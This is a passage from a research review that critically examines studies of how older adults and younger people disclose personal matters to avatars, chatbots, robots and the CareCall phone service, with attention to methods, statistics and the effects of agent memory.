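Razavi and colleagues acknowledge that some markers did not rise. They explain that talk about family, friends and personal concerns is somewhat intimate but "need not involve high self-disclosure", and that people used more pronouns when introducing themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had selected these categories as possible signs of disclosure, and setting aside those that did not rise makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. The papers' abstracts mention only the conclusion.

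Drives are weak evidence of self-disclosure. *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015* (Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues, 2015), the LIWC manual, includes words such as "success", "better", "friend" and "benefit" in this category. Anyone who answers a question about their life goals will probably use some of these words, whether or not the answer is private. Drives are also not among the markers of disclosure in the earlier studies that Razavi and colleagues summarize.

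The use of personal-concern words also depends on the question. Many of these words are about work, leisure or money, so people would be expected to use them more when discussing medium topics such as jobs, travel and managing money than when discussing their personal qualities. Growing older is an exception among the hard topics, with one of the three highest personal-concern scores of any topic. It must have scored at least 7%, because the medium topics averaged 7.07% and none of them was in the top three. If the four hard topics carried roughly equal weight, the other three averaged only about 3%.

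Kleinert and colleagues' composite score can't be calculated in full because the Rochester papers don't report social words as a whole. Its other parts, pronouns and emotion words, add up to about 15.3 for easy topics, 14.7 for medium and 15.8 for hard. A researcher who used that score would probably have concluded that the topic made little difference.

The rise in negative emotion words is the result that looks most like deeper disclosure, because these words were more frequent in disclosures to Joanna, the spoken planner that Ferland and colleagues studied. But it comes from very little speech. Nine people and four topics allow for at most 36 conversations, and some recordings are missing. At an average of 3.4 turns per conversation, the hard topics probably produced about 5,500 words. About 46 of these would have been negative emotion words, compared with 28 at the rate for easy topics.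 One unhappy person could account for the 18-word difference. The papers report no significance tests for any of the markers in the table.

Negative words were also not especially common compared with everyday speech. The LIWC manual reports that negative emotion words make up an average of 1.19% of words in 3,232 transcripts of everyday speech, which is more than in LISSA's hard conversations. But Razavi and colleagues may have counted only words for anxiety, anger and sadness. Those make up 0.73% of everyday speech, so the hard topics would be slightly above average. When experimenters ask people to write about deeply emotional subjects, the manual's average for negative emotion words is 2.12%. This gap is hard to interpret because writing differs from speech, older people tend to use fewer negative words, and LISSA was discouraging such words, but it does suggest that participants were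 not disclosing their deepest feelings.

### Rates and counts

Whether people disclosed more on hard topics also depends on whether one looks at the share of words or the number of words. People talked for longer on hard topics, so a marker can become less frequent per hundred words and still occur more often in each turn. Multiplying each percentage by the average length of a turn gives these rough numbers of words per turn:

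| Marker | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Negative emotion words | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Personal-concern words | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

These figures are approximate, because the product of two averages can differ from the actual average number of these words per turn, but the pattern is clear. On hard topics, first-person pronouns make up a slightly smaller share of words than on easy ones, but their number per turn is about two-thirds higher. Personal-concern words also make up a smaller share on hard topics, but there are more of them per turn.

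The better measure depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much a listener learned about the speaker might prefer counts, since a person who says "I" five times has probably revealed more than one who says it three times. But counts of nearly every kind of word rise when people talk for longer. The words "a", "an" and "the" make up 4.34% of everyday speech in the LIWC manual, so at that rate they would rise from 1.4 to 2.4 per turn between easy and hard topics, even though articles aren't a sign of confiding. The higher pronoun count therefore adds little information beyond the length of the turns.

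Percentages avoid this problem but favor short, plain answers. If LISSA asks about hobbies and a woman says "I knit and I garden", two of her five words are first-person pronouns, or 40%. If it asks about growing older and she tells a long story about her sister's fall and how much it frightened her, the share may be much lower, even though this answer is more private. Neither a rate nor a count can replace reading what she said, and the papers report no human ratings of how much users disclosed.

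Turn length may also have affected the sentiment scores. Razavi and colleagues used VADER, a program that rates the tone of a text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and ignored the sign to measure strength of feeling. The average was 0.43 for easy topics, 0.62 for medium and 0.63 for hard, although the experts considered medium and hard topics different in intensity. VADER's usual overall score is the sum of the individual word ratings, scaled to fit its range, so a long turn tends to score more strongly than a short one in the same tone. Medium-topic turns were about 18 words longer than easy-topic turns, which could explain much of the increase from easy to medium.

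The scores for single topics are also a reason for caution. Health had the highest topic score that the papers report (0.76), and family was close to neutral (0.045). People may have felt cheerful about their health, or they may have used words such as "good" and "healthy" while describing their diets. Comments about growing older averaged 0.37 but varied widely, and some were negative.

### Topic, order and practice

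The best-supported difference in the table is in turn length. A separate analysis in the papers gives slightly higher averages of 32.73 words for easy topics, 51.41 for medium and 57.60 for hard, and found that topic class had a significant effect. But turns also became longer over the study, and the designers had put easier topics first so that users could get comfortable before LISSA asked anything intimate. All the topics in the first session were easy, and there were no easy topics in the last three sessions.

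The average turn length rose from topic to topic (a correlation of 0.76 with the topic's place in the order) and from session to session (0.81). The 2022 paper interprets this as a sign that users grew more comfortable with LISSA. They may also have learned what kind of answer to give, or found the later topics more interesting. Only five of the nine people showed a significant increase over time. People completed between seven and nine sessions, so if the more talkative users completed more, the averages for the last sessions would rise even if nobody changed.

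According to the schedule, easy topics came in session 2.9 on average, hard ones in session 5.0 and medium ones in session 6.6. Practice could therefore explain why people said less on easy topics than on the rest, but not why they said more on hard topics than on medium ones, because the hard ones came earlier on average. That last difference is only about six words, though, and turn lengths within each class varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 34 words.

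Razavi and colleagues found that answers grew significantly longer over the sessions for medium topics (a correlation of 0.81) and hard topics (0.94), but not for easy ones. Growing comfort should have lengthened answers to easy topics too, since these ran from the first session to the sixth. People may open up over time only when a topic gives them something to open up about, which would fit Altman and Taylor's onion model. But the hard-topic trend appears to rest on just four averages, one for each topic, and its significance is borderline (the papers give p = 0.05). It means that people talked longer about life goals in session 7 than about themselves in session 3, perhaps simply because they had more to say about life goals.

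Coaching may also have changed users' tone. They became slightly more positive relative to LISSA as the study went on (a correlation of 0.35), while receiving advice to speak more positively.

Much of the research on conversations with chatbots has similar problems. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, point out that depth, topic, order and duration tend to vary together in natural conversations, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. They therefore generate conversations between language models and simulated users, so they can change what a user disclosed earlier while keeping the current level of disclosure the same. This tests how the models respond, but it can't show how a 75-year-old would. LISSA's designers, however, controlled the order of topics and could have varied it between people. If half the users had discussed life goals in session 3 and themselves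 in session 7, the effects of topic and practice would have been much easier to separate, although nine people would still have been too few for a firm answer.

Even a clear effect of topic would not show that the avatar drew out unusual disclosures, because the study did not compare LISSA with a human listener. The control group used educational material and had no comparable conversations. Older people often tell strangers about illness and loss, and the participants might have said just as much about growing older to a volunteer who asked the same questions.

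### Company and difficult conversations

Some users enjoyed LISSA's company. In comments Razavi and colleagues collected at the end, one liked "having someone to talk to, even though it was a computer", and another compared it to having a visitor at home. A third said the topics had helped with self-reflection and led to deeper conversations. Others were less enthusiastic. A 69-year-old woman who lived alone found LISSA's responses unnatural and complained that it interrupted her. She suggested that human partners might be more motivating.

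None of this shows emotional reliance, which the study did not measure. Ali and colleagues asked about loneliness, but used the answers to describe the participants at the start, not as an outcome. They stress that LISSA is a coaching program, not a companion. Regular use isn't evidence of reliance either. Staff sent participants a link every three days and contacted those who fell behind, so people may have kept going because they had agreed to take part. On a standard ten-item usability questionnaire, the statement about wanting to use the program frequently received the lowest score, though answers varied widely. The low average doesn't suggest dependence, but it could mask a participant who did want to use the program often.

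Razavi and colleagues argue that an avatar could instead let older people practice the difficult conversations they eventually face about health care, end-of-life decisions and giving up driving. The study supports part of this argument. Its users talked at length about driving and aging, which suggests that at least some older people will discuss such subjects with an avatar for several minutes at a time, even when its replies are scripted.

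The trial did not test whether this prepares them for the real conversation. In the role-plays, participants introduced themselves to a group at a senior center and interviewed for a volunteer position. Telling a daughter that one wants to keep the car, or a doctor that one wants no more treatment, requires different skills. It may also require saying negative things plainly, which LISSA's feedback would discourage.

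The researchers call for larger studies with other age and cultural groups, and for research that can establish causes as well as correlations. They warn that mistaken feedback could discourage users, and they told participants not to take the feedback too personally. Ali and colleagues say they developed the feedback software with mostly white, highly educated older adults, so it may misjudge people who speak or express themselves differently.

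## Telling a machine and telling a person: the comparison experiments

The Rochester study had no human listener for comparison. Several experiments do compare telling a machine with telling a person, mostly among students or other adults under 65. Their results disagree, partly because "talking to a machine" can mean either that a machine produces the partner's words or that the participant believes it does. Researchers can vary these separately by having a hidden person operate an avatar or by telling participants that a program is a person.

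### Virtual interviewers and supposed chatbots

An early experiment used SimSensei, an on-screen interviewer that nods, smiles and expresses sympathy. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with happier subjects. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), recruited 239 adults aged 18 to 65 through Craigslist ads. They told some that SimSensei was a computer program, and others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. In each group, some people met an automated interviewer and others met one operated by a hidden person.

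People who believed they were talking to a program reported less fear of being judged badly (an average score of 16.54, against 18.61) and less effort to make a good impression (56.29 against 59.76). Neither score depended on who actually operated the interviewer. The effects were modest. Gratch and colleagues put the difference in fear at 0.75 standard deviations, but their test statistic implies about 0.4. They also discarded many sessions, some because participants did not believe what they had been told about the interviewer, which left at most 145 people in the analysis.

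These were questionnaire scores, and Gratch and colleagues had no direct measure of what people revealed. A journal article that Lucas and colleagues published the same year did cover disclosure. People opened up more when they thought they were speaking only to a computer, according to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*

The human in this comparison was an unseen stranger listening in, and may well have inhibited people more than a kind nurse sitting beside them would have. One participant complained about the people in the other room and added, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The finding is probably most relevant to older adults who suspect that their avatar passes on what they tell it.

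Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) studied the effects of confiding. They had participants talk about either their feelings or plain facts with a partner they believed was a chatbot or a person. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, the 98 participants benefited as much emotionally, relationally and psychologically from a supposed chatbot as from a person, and the psychological benefits came from talking about feelings. Since the experimenters decided what people talked about, the study can't show whether people would have volunteered more to a chatbot. With four groups of about 25, it could also easily have missed a moderate difference between chatbot and person.

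### The closeness experiments

Kleinert and colleagues varied both the real source of the partner's words and what participants believed about that source. They measured disclosure with a composite score that adds up self-related pronouns, emotion words and social words. Their 492 participants were heterosexual university students in Germany, aged 18 to 35, with a mean age of 23. The researchers excluded anyone with mental health problems or in psychotherapy, so they probably missed some of the people with the most to confide.

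The students took part online in a 15-minute text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, a set of questions designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Each student first sat in a virtual waiting room while the software ran a fake search for a partner of the same gender. After three warm-up questions (name and age, home town, field of study), the student rated how close they felt to this partner. They then answered either eight small-talk questions or eight personal ones, about topics such as their most treasured memory and what they value in a friendship. After each answer, they had to spend at least 25 seconds reading the partner's answer to the same question. At the end they rated closeness again by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each picture showing more overlap than the last.

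The researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand and added random delays to make the exchange seem live. The human answers came from three women and three men picked at random from 20 students who had typed replies in a laboratory. For the AI answers, the researchers had asked Google's PaLM 2, a language model now long out of date, to invent six typical students and reply as each of them. The names, ages and other warm-up details came from the AI's characters in every condition, so they could not make one kind of partner more appealing.

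In this setup, no partner could react to what participants wrote. Closeness depends heavily on feeling understood in Reis and Shaver's model, but students here could base any sense of closeness only on what the partner had revealed. This helps isolate the effect of the partner's disclosures, but it also makes the experiment quite unlike talking to a real chatbot, which responds to every message.

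In the first study, all 322 students believed that their partner was human. They were randomly assigned to read human or AI answers, and to answer either small-talk or personal questions. The second study used only personal questions. It compared the 164 students from the first study who had answered personal questions with 170 new students who believed that their partner was an AI, although about half of the new students were reading human answers. The table shows average closeness after the conversation, on a scale from 1 to 9. The bottom row is an estimate based on averages that Kleinert and colleagues published for larger groups.

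| Participants believed the partner was | Questions | Human-written answers | AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Human | Personal | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| AI | Personal | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

Students who thought their partner was human felt closer to the AI's characters than to real people when the conversation used personal questions (p = 0.028). With small talk, they felt closer to the real people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Believing that the partner was an AI lowered closeness by about half a point on average.

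The paper's title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The bottom row fits this, since the AI's lead has practically disappeared. However, a direct test of whether the label changed the size of that lead was not significant (p = 0.155), so "only" is stronger than the evidence. Students who believed they had an AI partner also felt about one point closer at the end than after the warm-up. Some of that increase may have come from answering personal questions rather than from having a partner, because no group answered them without one.

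Overall, personal questions did not produce more closeness than small talk (4.17 against 4.06). They clearly did in Leckfor and colleagues' experiment with pairs of American students, who were talking to someone who could answer back. Perhaps revealing something personal brings people closer mainly when the listener responds to it, which would fit Reis and Shaver's model.

### Who disclosed more

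Kleinert and colleagues ran LIWC on both sides of the conversation to find out why the AI's characters did better on personal questions. The AI's answers were about as long as the human answers but had a higher average disclosure score (38.03 compared with 32.31). Students tended to feel closer to partners whose answers scored higher (correlation of 0.24).

The students themselves scored 34.80 with an AI partner and 33.26 with a human one. The difference is just significant (p = 0.049) but tiny, equal to about three extra words in the whole conversation, since each student wrote just under 200. Their scores also rose slightly with their partner's (a correlation of 0.18), as reciprocity would predict. Kleinert and colleagues write in their discussion that students' own disclosure was also associated with closeness, but their results show no significant link (a correlation of 0.12, p = 0.139).

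The AI disclosed more than people did, although it had no life to reveal. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back on emotional subjects because a listener might react badly or misuse what they hear, a risk an AI doesn't face. The human partners also had a particular reason for caution, because they typed their answers believing that somebody else in the same room would read them afterward.

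But the score only counts words, so PaLM 2 may have been more sentimental than the students. The comparison also used only six invented characters and six real people. The invented characters all came from one session with one model, so they may have shared other qualities that made people like them, such as warmth or a knack for telling a neat story.

In the second study, students who believed they were writing to an AI had almost the same disclosure score as those who believed they were writing to a human (34.14 and 34.05). But they wrote less (about 182 words compared with 198), so in total they disclosed slightly less, if anything. Kleinert and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation.

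### A person, a robot and a smart speaker

In three laboratory experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants, Guy Laban and colleagues had each person talk aloud in turn to a human, a small humanoid robot called NAO, and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker. Each listener asked one or two personal questions on subjects such as money, family or health. A hidden operator ran the two machines from a script, and the human listener also followed a strict protocol. Because every participant spoke to all three, talkative people could not end up mostly with one kind of listener.

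*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (Chiang, Laban and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier findings that, in single sessions, people tended to share less with a robot or a smart speaker than with a human, and were often aware of adjusting what they disclosed. They used a higher pitch with the childlike robot and a clearer voice with the smart speaker. How positive or negative their words were depended on the topic, not the listener. Other research cited in the paper found that people who feel lonely, stressed or low tend to disclose more to robots, so the average may not hold for the people companies and care services most want to reach.

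For the 2025 reanalysis, Chiang and colleagues converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and used software to group similar answers. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then named each group's theme. If people saved certain subjects for certain listeners, some groups would contain disproportionately many answers to one listener. None of the nine groups departed significantly from an even split. The group closest to significance contained 24 answers about poor feedback from lecturers, only 12% of which were addressed to the robot (p = 0.093).

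This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the listeners' questions set the subjects. The first experiment asked about academic assessment, student finances and university-life balance, and the software found three themes: lecturers' feedback, money and university life. People asked about money will mostly talk about money, whoever asks. The result makes it unlikely that people dodged the machines' questions altogether, but it doesn't show how private their answers were, since two people can both talk about family and reveal very different amounts.

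### Fear of judgment or a forthcoming partner

People might tell a machine more because they don't expect it to judge them, or because it tells them more about itself than a person would and they do the same.

Gratch and colleagues' experiment favors the fear-of-judgment explanation. SimSensei behaved the same way whatever people believed about it, so reciprocity, or opening up because a partner does, can't explain why those who believed they were talking to a program were less afraid. Kleinert and colleagues' first study favors reciprocity. All the participants thought they were writing to a human, so the slightly higher disclosure to the AI can't have come from feeling safer with a machine.

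Their second study counts against fear of judgment as the explanation, since believing in an AI partner did not raise disclosure at all. However, the questions were about treasured memories and friendship, which are not very shameful subjects. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler, which found that people disclose more on computer forms than in traditional assessments, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatized. If the Freiburg students had answered questions about drinking or debt, the AI label might have made them more open. Their partner was also an unseen stranger of about their own age, so they may have had little fear of judgment even when they believed the partner was human.

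Laban and colleagues' finding does not fit either explanation well, because people disclosed the most to the human, who could judge them. Chiang and colleagues note that people often simplify their speech for a robot to make up for its supposed limits. Someone who doubts that a smart speaker can follow a long story about their mother will presumably tell a short one. Modern chatbots follow long stories easily, so this may be less of an obstacle now than it was at the time of the experiments.

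*Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reviews earlier work, including a finding by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues that people disclosed more readily to a chatbot than to a human because they thought machines handled information more securely. People can hold this belief about privacy without fearing judgment. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* reports mixed evidence on chatbots that talk about themselves. One drew deeper thoughts and feelings from its users over time, but another failed to create intimacy even though its disclosures were deep.

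Users' own accounts mostly mention judgment. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes one user who calls AI a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". The word "action" shows that this person also wants to avoid what a human listener might do next, which could be to get help.

### Where older adults are missing

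Kleinert and colleagues' oldest participant was 35. Gratch and colleagues accepted people up to 65 but published results only for the whole sample. Laban and colleagues asked about student life in their first experiment. None of these studies directly compares older and younger people, so applying their results to a 78-year-old takes some guesswork.

Older people might disclose no more to a machine than to a person, since many already tell strangers about illness and bereavement. But telling a person can have serious consequences for them. A woman who admits to her daughter that she has fallen twice may end up in a care home, and a man who tells his doctor that he got lost on the way to the shops may lose his license. They might tell a machine about these things first, provided they believe the conversation will stay private.

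Polls do include older people, although they measure what people remember and are willing to admit. In a June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,126 American adults, 13% said they had confided in a chatbot about a problem or secret they had told no one else. The figure was 23% among adults under 30, which implies roughly one in ten among those 30 and older. Verasight's *A third have told an AI something* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 32% in the past 30 days alone. That poll had only 353 respondents, and it asked about things they hadn't told "the people close to them", which would include things they had told a therapist or a stranger.

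Two larger surveys from 2026 show how the more personal uses of AI vary with age. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers 5,119 American adults, and the Elon University survey screened 4,031 adult internet users:

| Share of each age group | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots (Pew Research Center) | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center) | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
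| Use them for companionship (Pew Research Center) | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Used AI for a social or personal purpose in the past six months (Imagining the Digital Future Center) | 36% | 38% | 17% | 14% |

Older people are less likely than younger people to use chatbots for emotional support, and their lower use of chatbots overall explains only part of this gap. Among people who use chatbots, about three in ten adults under 30 use them for support, compared with about one in eleven of those aged 65 or over. The figures in the last row are much higher because the Elon researchers counted as "AI companion users" anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. Many of these people would not meet a stricter definition of companionship use.

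In the Elon survey, 1,000 of these users then answered a question about whether they ever tell AI things that they would not tell other people. Of those aged 18 to 44, 45% said yes, compared with 28% of those aged 45 or over (Rainie and Husser, 2026, full tables). People over 65 made up only 11% of the sample, or about 114 respondents, and the tables group them with everyone else aged 45 or over. If they answered like the rest of that group, about 4% of internet users over 65 tell AI things that they would not tell other people.

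Differences in how much people use AI may explain some of the age difference. Younger respondents were more likely to use chatbots every day, and 53% of the survey's heaviest AI users told AI things they would not tell others, compared with 14% of the lightest. Confiding was also more common among people with few social connections (47%) than among those with many (32%). An isolated older person who talks to a chatbot daily could therefore be far more likely to confide in it than the average person their age.

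In the same survey, users said how much they would miss talking to AI about personal matters if they no longer could. Among those aged 45 or over, 56% would not miss it at all, compared with 26% of younger users, and 10% would miss it a lot, compared with 32%. Missing it a lot is milder than emotional reliance, and the published tables don't show whether the older people who would miss AI are the ones who confide in it.

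## CareCall and other agents designed to draw older people out

Most of the comparison experiments lasted a single session, so the listener never had to recall an earlier one. An agent meant to keep an older person company or check on their health has to get them talking again the next week, and it is of little use if they only say "fine, thanks". Designers have tried having agents remember earlier conversations, talk about themselves, ask cheerful questions and pass on family news. In 2025, Guo and colleagues presented a language-model agent built specifically to increase older adults' self-disclosure. CareCall, a South Korean phone service that initially had no memory but later gained one, provides a detailed record of what people say in everyday use.

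### How CareCall remembers

CareCall comes from the South Korean internet company NAVER. Once a week, it phones people who live alone and chats with them for a couple of minutes about how they are. Municipalities began using it in November 2021, after a new law called for action on "lonely deaths" among isolated people. By October 2022 it was calling about 6,000 people, most of them on low incomes. Public officers recommended the service to them and monitored recordings of the calls. If someone mentioned skipped meals, poor sleep or a health problem, or missed several calls in a row, an officer got in touch.

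The first version of CareCall kept no memory of earlier calls. Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023) gathered the views of 19 users, five staff who monitored calls and ten developers in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*. Users said the calls eased their loneliness, and they liked being asked about hobbies as well as health. But they found CareCall impersonal because it never followed up on what they had told it.

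NAVER added long-term memory to CareCall in September 2022. After each call, a language model summarizes anything noteworthy the person said about five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and places they visit. The software adds the summary to the person's record and deletes outdated information, such as a note about clinic visits for leg pain once the treatment is over. During the next call, the conversation model receives this record along with everything said so far in the call. It may then ask "How does your leg feel?", but it isn't guaranteed to. The developers trained it on sample dialogues that gave health top priority, followed by meals and sleep, and then places and pets.

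### What callers said with and without the memory

In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,252 calls and interviewed nine users to find out what difference the memory made. They used the first ten weeks of calls from 66 people who had the memory from the start (576 calls) and from 81 who had only the version without it (676 calls). The two groups lived in the same two cities but in different municipalities. The researchers did not know the callers' ages. Some callers mentioned being in their seventies or eighties, but the service also calls people in their forties and fifties, so this is not purely a study of older adults. The nine interviewees were 61 to 81. Four of the five researchers worked at NAVER or had an internship there.

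Three researchers read the transcripts and coded each exchange (one CareCall turn and the person's reply). They coded "I'm not feeling well" as a simple disclosure about health and "I still have some pain in my legs" as a detailed one. Other codes covered medical care, meals, sleep, activities and reactions to CareCall. In a trial round, the coders agreed at least 80% of the time on 17 of the 19 codes. But they almost certainly were not blind to the groups, because a question about last week's back pain reveals which version of CareCall the person had.

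These are the frequencies of some of the codes, as a percentage of the number of calls:

| What people talked about | With memory | Without memory | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health problems, in detail | 59.4% | 26.9% | Yes |
| Medical care, in detail | 31.8% | 13.5% | Yes |
| Meals, in detail | 17.5% | 4.3% | Yes |
| Attitude to their own health | 13.9% | 6.8% | Yes |
| Social activities, in detail | 16.5% | 11.0% | No |
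| Sleep, in detail | 10.9% | 7.8% | No |
| Physical activity, in detail | 11.6% | 22.3% | Yes |
| Hobbies | 3.3% | 6.5% | No |

People gave more detailed answers when CareCall had a memory, and health problems and medical care account for about 85% of the net increase. Talk about physical activity fell by half. A call ends after at most 15 exchanges, so talking about a bad back leaves less time to talk about walks in the park. Jo and colleagues conclude that the choice of what CareCall remembers steered the conversations.

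One woman told CareCall in her first call that she had pain all over and that it was hard to describe. In the third call, CareCall asked about the insomnia she had mentioned, and she said she had had it for about 15 years and that her medication no longer worked. By the tenth call, she said she needed a knee replacement and couldn't afford it, which a welfare officer would want to know. Without its memory of earlier calls, CareCall asked another woman, who had already mentioned her leg pain, whether she exercised regularly. When it later asked if she had any discomfort, she told it to stop, because she was always in pain.

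The comparison calls for caution. Simple disclosures about medical care rose from 45.4% to 84.7%, but this may partly reflect questions such as "Are you still seeing the doctor?", which a person can hardly answer without mentioning medical care. Under Ravichander and Black's rule, which counts only what people volunteer, many of these answers would not be disclosures. The detailed codes are better evidence, though a specific question also tends to get a specific answer. The coders also counted a disclosure every time it came up, even if the person had said the same thing the week before. That makes sense for a health service, which needs to know whether someone's back still hurts, but a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that people disclosed anything new.

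The way the researchers chose the groups also favors the memory group. They left out 27 people with whom CareCall had never used its memory in ten weeks. Some of these people had probably said little worth remembering, and the researchers did not similarly screen out quiet people from the other group. By a rough calculation, if the 27 had answered as many calls as everyone else and never given any details, including them would lower the memory group's rate of detailed health disclosures from 59% to about 42%, still well above the other group's 27%. However, the memory group's lead in detailed disclosures of all kinds would shrink from about 60 per 100 calls to 17. The result for health therefore looks fairly solid, but the claim that memory increases disclosure in general looks weaker.

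The two sets of calls also came from different parts of 2022, spring and autumn. ChatGPT appeared near the end of the autumn period, and Jo and colleagues note that it may have changed how people saw such software.

Within the memory group, each additional reference CareCall made to an earlier call was associated with a 7.7% increase in the detail people gave. A 76-year-old man similarly said in his interview that he mostly answered yes or no at first, but began to say more when CareCall asked whether he was taking his pills. But people who say more also give CareCall more to refer back to, which probably explains some of the association.

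### Quiet callers, chronic illness and privacy

CareCall's memory can only help with people who have already told it something. The 27 excluded people made up 29% of those in the memory sample who had answered at least two calls in the first month, and the study can't show what would get them to talk. People still disregarded CareCall when it had the memory, and the researchers coded this at similar rates with it (24.1%) and without it (22.3%). They suspect that many of these cases happened because the person and the software talked over each other.

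One woman using the version that did not remember earlier calls told it in the third call to stop playing a recording. She hung up on the next four calls without speaking. These calls failed as conversations, but they can still be useful to the municipality because an officer can look into why someone has stopped talking. Judging the service by how much people disclose would miss this benefit.

People with chronic illnesses had a different problem, because CareCall kept asking about their conditions as if they might recover. An 86-year-old woman told it that her back was the same as ever. It replied that she was getting regular treatment and would surely feel better in no time. She said she was too old to get better, but it kept asking in later calls. Another woman had lost most of her teeth, and CareCall asked about them so often that she started answering "Yeah." Its memory recorded the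 conditions but not that they were permanent. CareCall's model was small even for its time, and a current one would probably identify tooth loss as permanent. Jo and colleagues suggest asking people with chronic illnesses how they manage day to day and what helps.

Better questions would not satisfy everyone. A 61-year-old man wanted CareCall to act as if it did not know he had been ill, because he saw no point in bringing it up. A 65-year-old man disliked being asked which medication he took, and mostly avoided the subject by saying "I'm doing alright", so CareCall's memory seems to have reduced his disclosure. Yet he had been impressed when it asked how his clinic visit had gone, and said he had felt as if it wasn't a machine. He was happy for it to remember that he had seen a doctor, but not the details of his treatment.

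This balance may be difficult to get right through wording alone. Jo and colleagues cite an experiment by Samuel Rhys Cox and colleagues that compared ways for a chatbot to refer to earlier conversations. People found the chatbot more intelligent and engaging when it repeated or paraphrased what they had said, but they also worried more about privacy. If it referred to the past only vaguely, they doubted that it had understood them. Letting people delete what CareCall has stored about them would help those worried about privacy, but an officer might then miss a serious illness.

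### Feeling remembered over ten conversations

The interviews suggest that people open up because they feel remembered, but the call logs don't record that feeling. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) tracked it from one conversation to the next, although in much younger people. In that study, 24 undergraduate and graduate students talked in English to a voice agent called InteLLA for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. InteLLA opened each session by mentioning something it had retrieved from an earlier one.

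After every session, the students rated the conversation on several scales from 1 to 7. For disclosure, they rated how comfortable they were discussing a wide range of topics and personal matters, not how much they actually revealed. Comfort rose by about 0.08 points per session, or 0.7 points from the first session to the last, and was the only rating that clearly increased. Their ratings of how familiar InteLLA felt and how well it seemed to remember them hardly changed on average.

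When students felt better remembered than usual in one session, they tended to be more comfortable disclosing in the next, and they enjoyed sessions more when they were more comfortable. Apart from this, feeling remembered had no clear link with enjoyment. The influence also seemed to run the other way, since students who had enjoyed a session more, or felt more familiar with InteLLA, were more likely to feel remembered next time. Sumida and colleagues conclude that the rating partly reflects how the relationship is going, not just how well the software's memory works.

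One of the two questions used for the memory rating was whether InteLLA understood the student. Feeling understood is very close to perceived responsiveness, which could encourage disclosure whether or not the listener has a good memory. Since every student used the version with a memory, the study can't separate being remembered from being understood. Comparing CareCall's two versions comes closer to testing the memory itself, but its users did not rate how well understood they felt.

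Memory lapses can also do lasting damage to a user's relationship with an agent. InteLLA failed to retain the name of one student's cat and repeated questions, and the student said that from then on they treated the sessions as speaking practice instead of trying to build a relationship. It would be useful to know whether a lonely 80-year-old would react the same way, or would tolerate more lapses if no one else asked about their life.

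Repeated conversations are expensive to study, so samples tend to be small. Sumida and colleagues compare their sample with that of Guy Laban and colleagues, who followed 39 people through ten sessions over five weeks. Neither study is a good substitute for following people in their seventies and eighties for months, measuring how much they reveal and asking how they feel about the agent.

### A robot that talks about itself

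An agent can also disclose something about itself first, as LISSA did. *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots* (Igarashi, Nihei and colleagues, 2022) tried this in the homes of seven people over 60 in Kamakura, Japan. Four of them had test scores that suggested mild cognitive impairment.

Each person kept a small talking robot called PaPeRo i on a living-room table for 20 days. For the first ten days, it only gave reminders about things like medication and hospital visits, ten times a day. For the next ten, it also addressed the person by name once a day, told them something about itself and then asked them a question. The researchers took these disclosures from blog posts by Japanese university students, choosing those that matched a standard self-disclosure questionnaire and leaving out religion, politics, money and sex.

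| Average per person | First ten days | Next ten days, with disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the robot | 5.7 | 10.6 |
| Total time | 113 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Positive words | 6.7 | 19.7 |
| Negative words | 5.7 | 17.9 |

All these increases were statistically significant. Emotional words increased more than total talking time, so the extra time alone doesn't explain the rise. But even in the second period, people talked to the robot for only a little over four minutes in ten days.

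It is also unclear whether the robot's disclosures caused the increase in conversations. The robot asked ten additional questions in the second period, and people had about five additional conversations. They might have talked just as much if it had asked the questions without revealing anything about itself. Everyone also had the silent period first, so they had ten days to get used to the robot before it began to talk about itself. Giving half the participants only the questions would have settled this, but the study would have needed many more than seven people.

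In group interviews, six of the seven participants had something good to say about the robot's disclosures and four had complaints. Some found it odd to hear about the robot's first love, or couldn't understand its point. Others gave it romantic advice. Three had started to picture the robot as a particular kind of person, in each case someone young, presumably because students had written its lines. A robot that talked about widowhood or bad knees might get a different response. Igarashi and colleagues cite an experiment by Noguchi and colleagues in which older adults who had suffered a loss liked a robot more when it disclosed a loss of its own. Such disclosures presumably help conversation, but the robot hasn't lost anyone, so a person who confides in it because they think it shares their grief is mistaken.

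### Questions that invite cheerful answers

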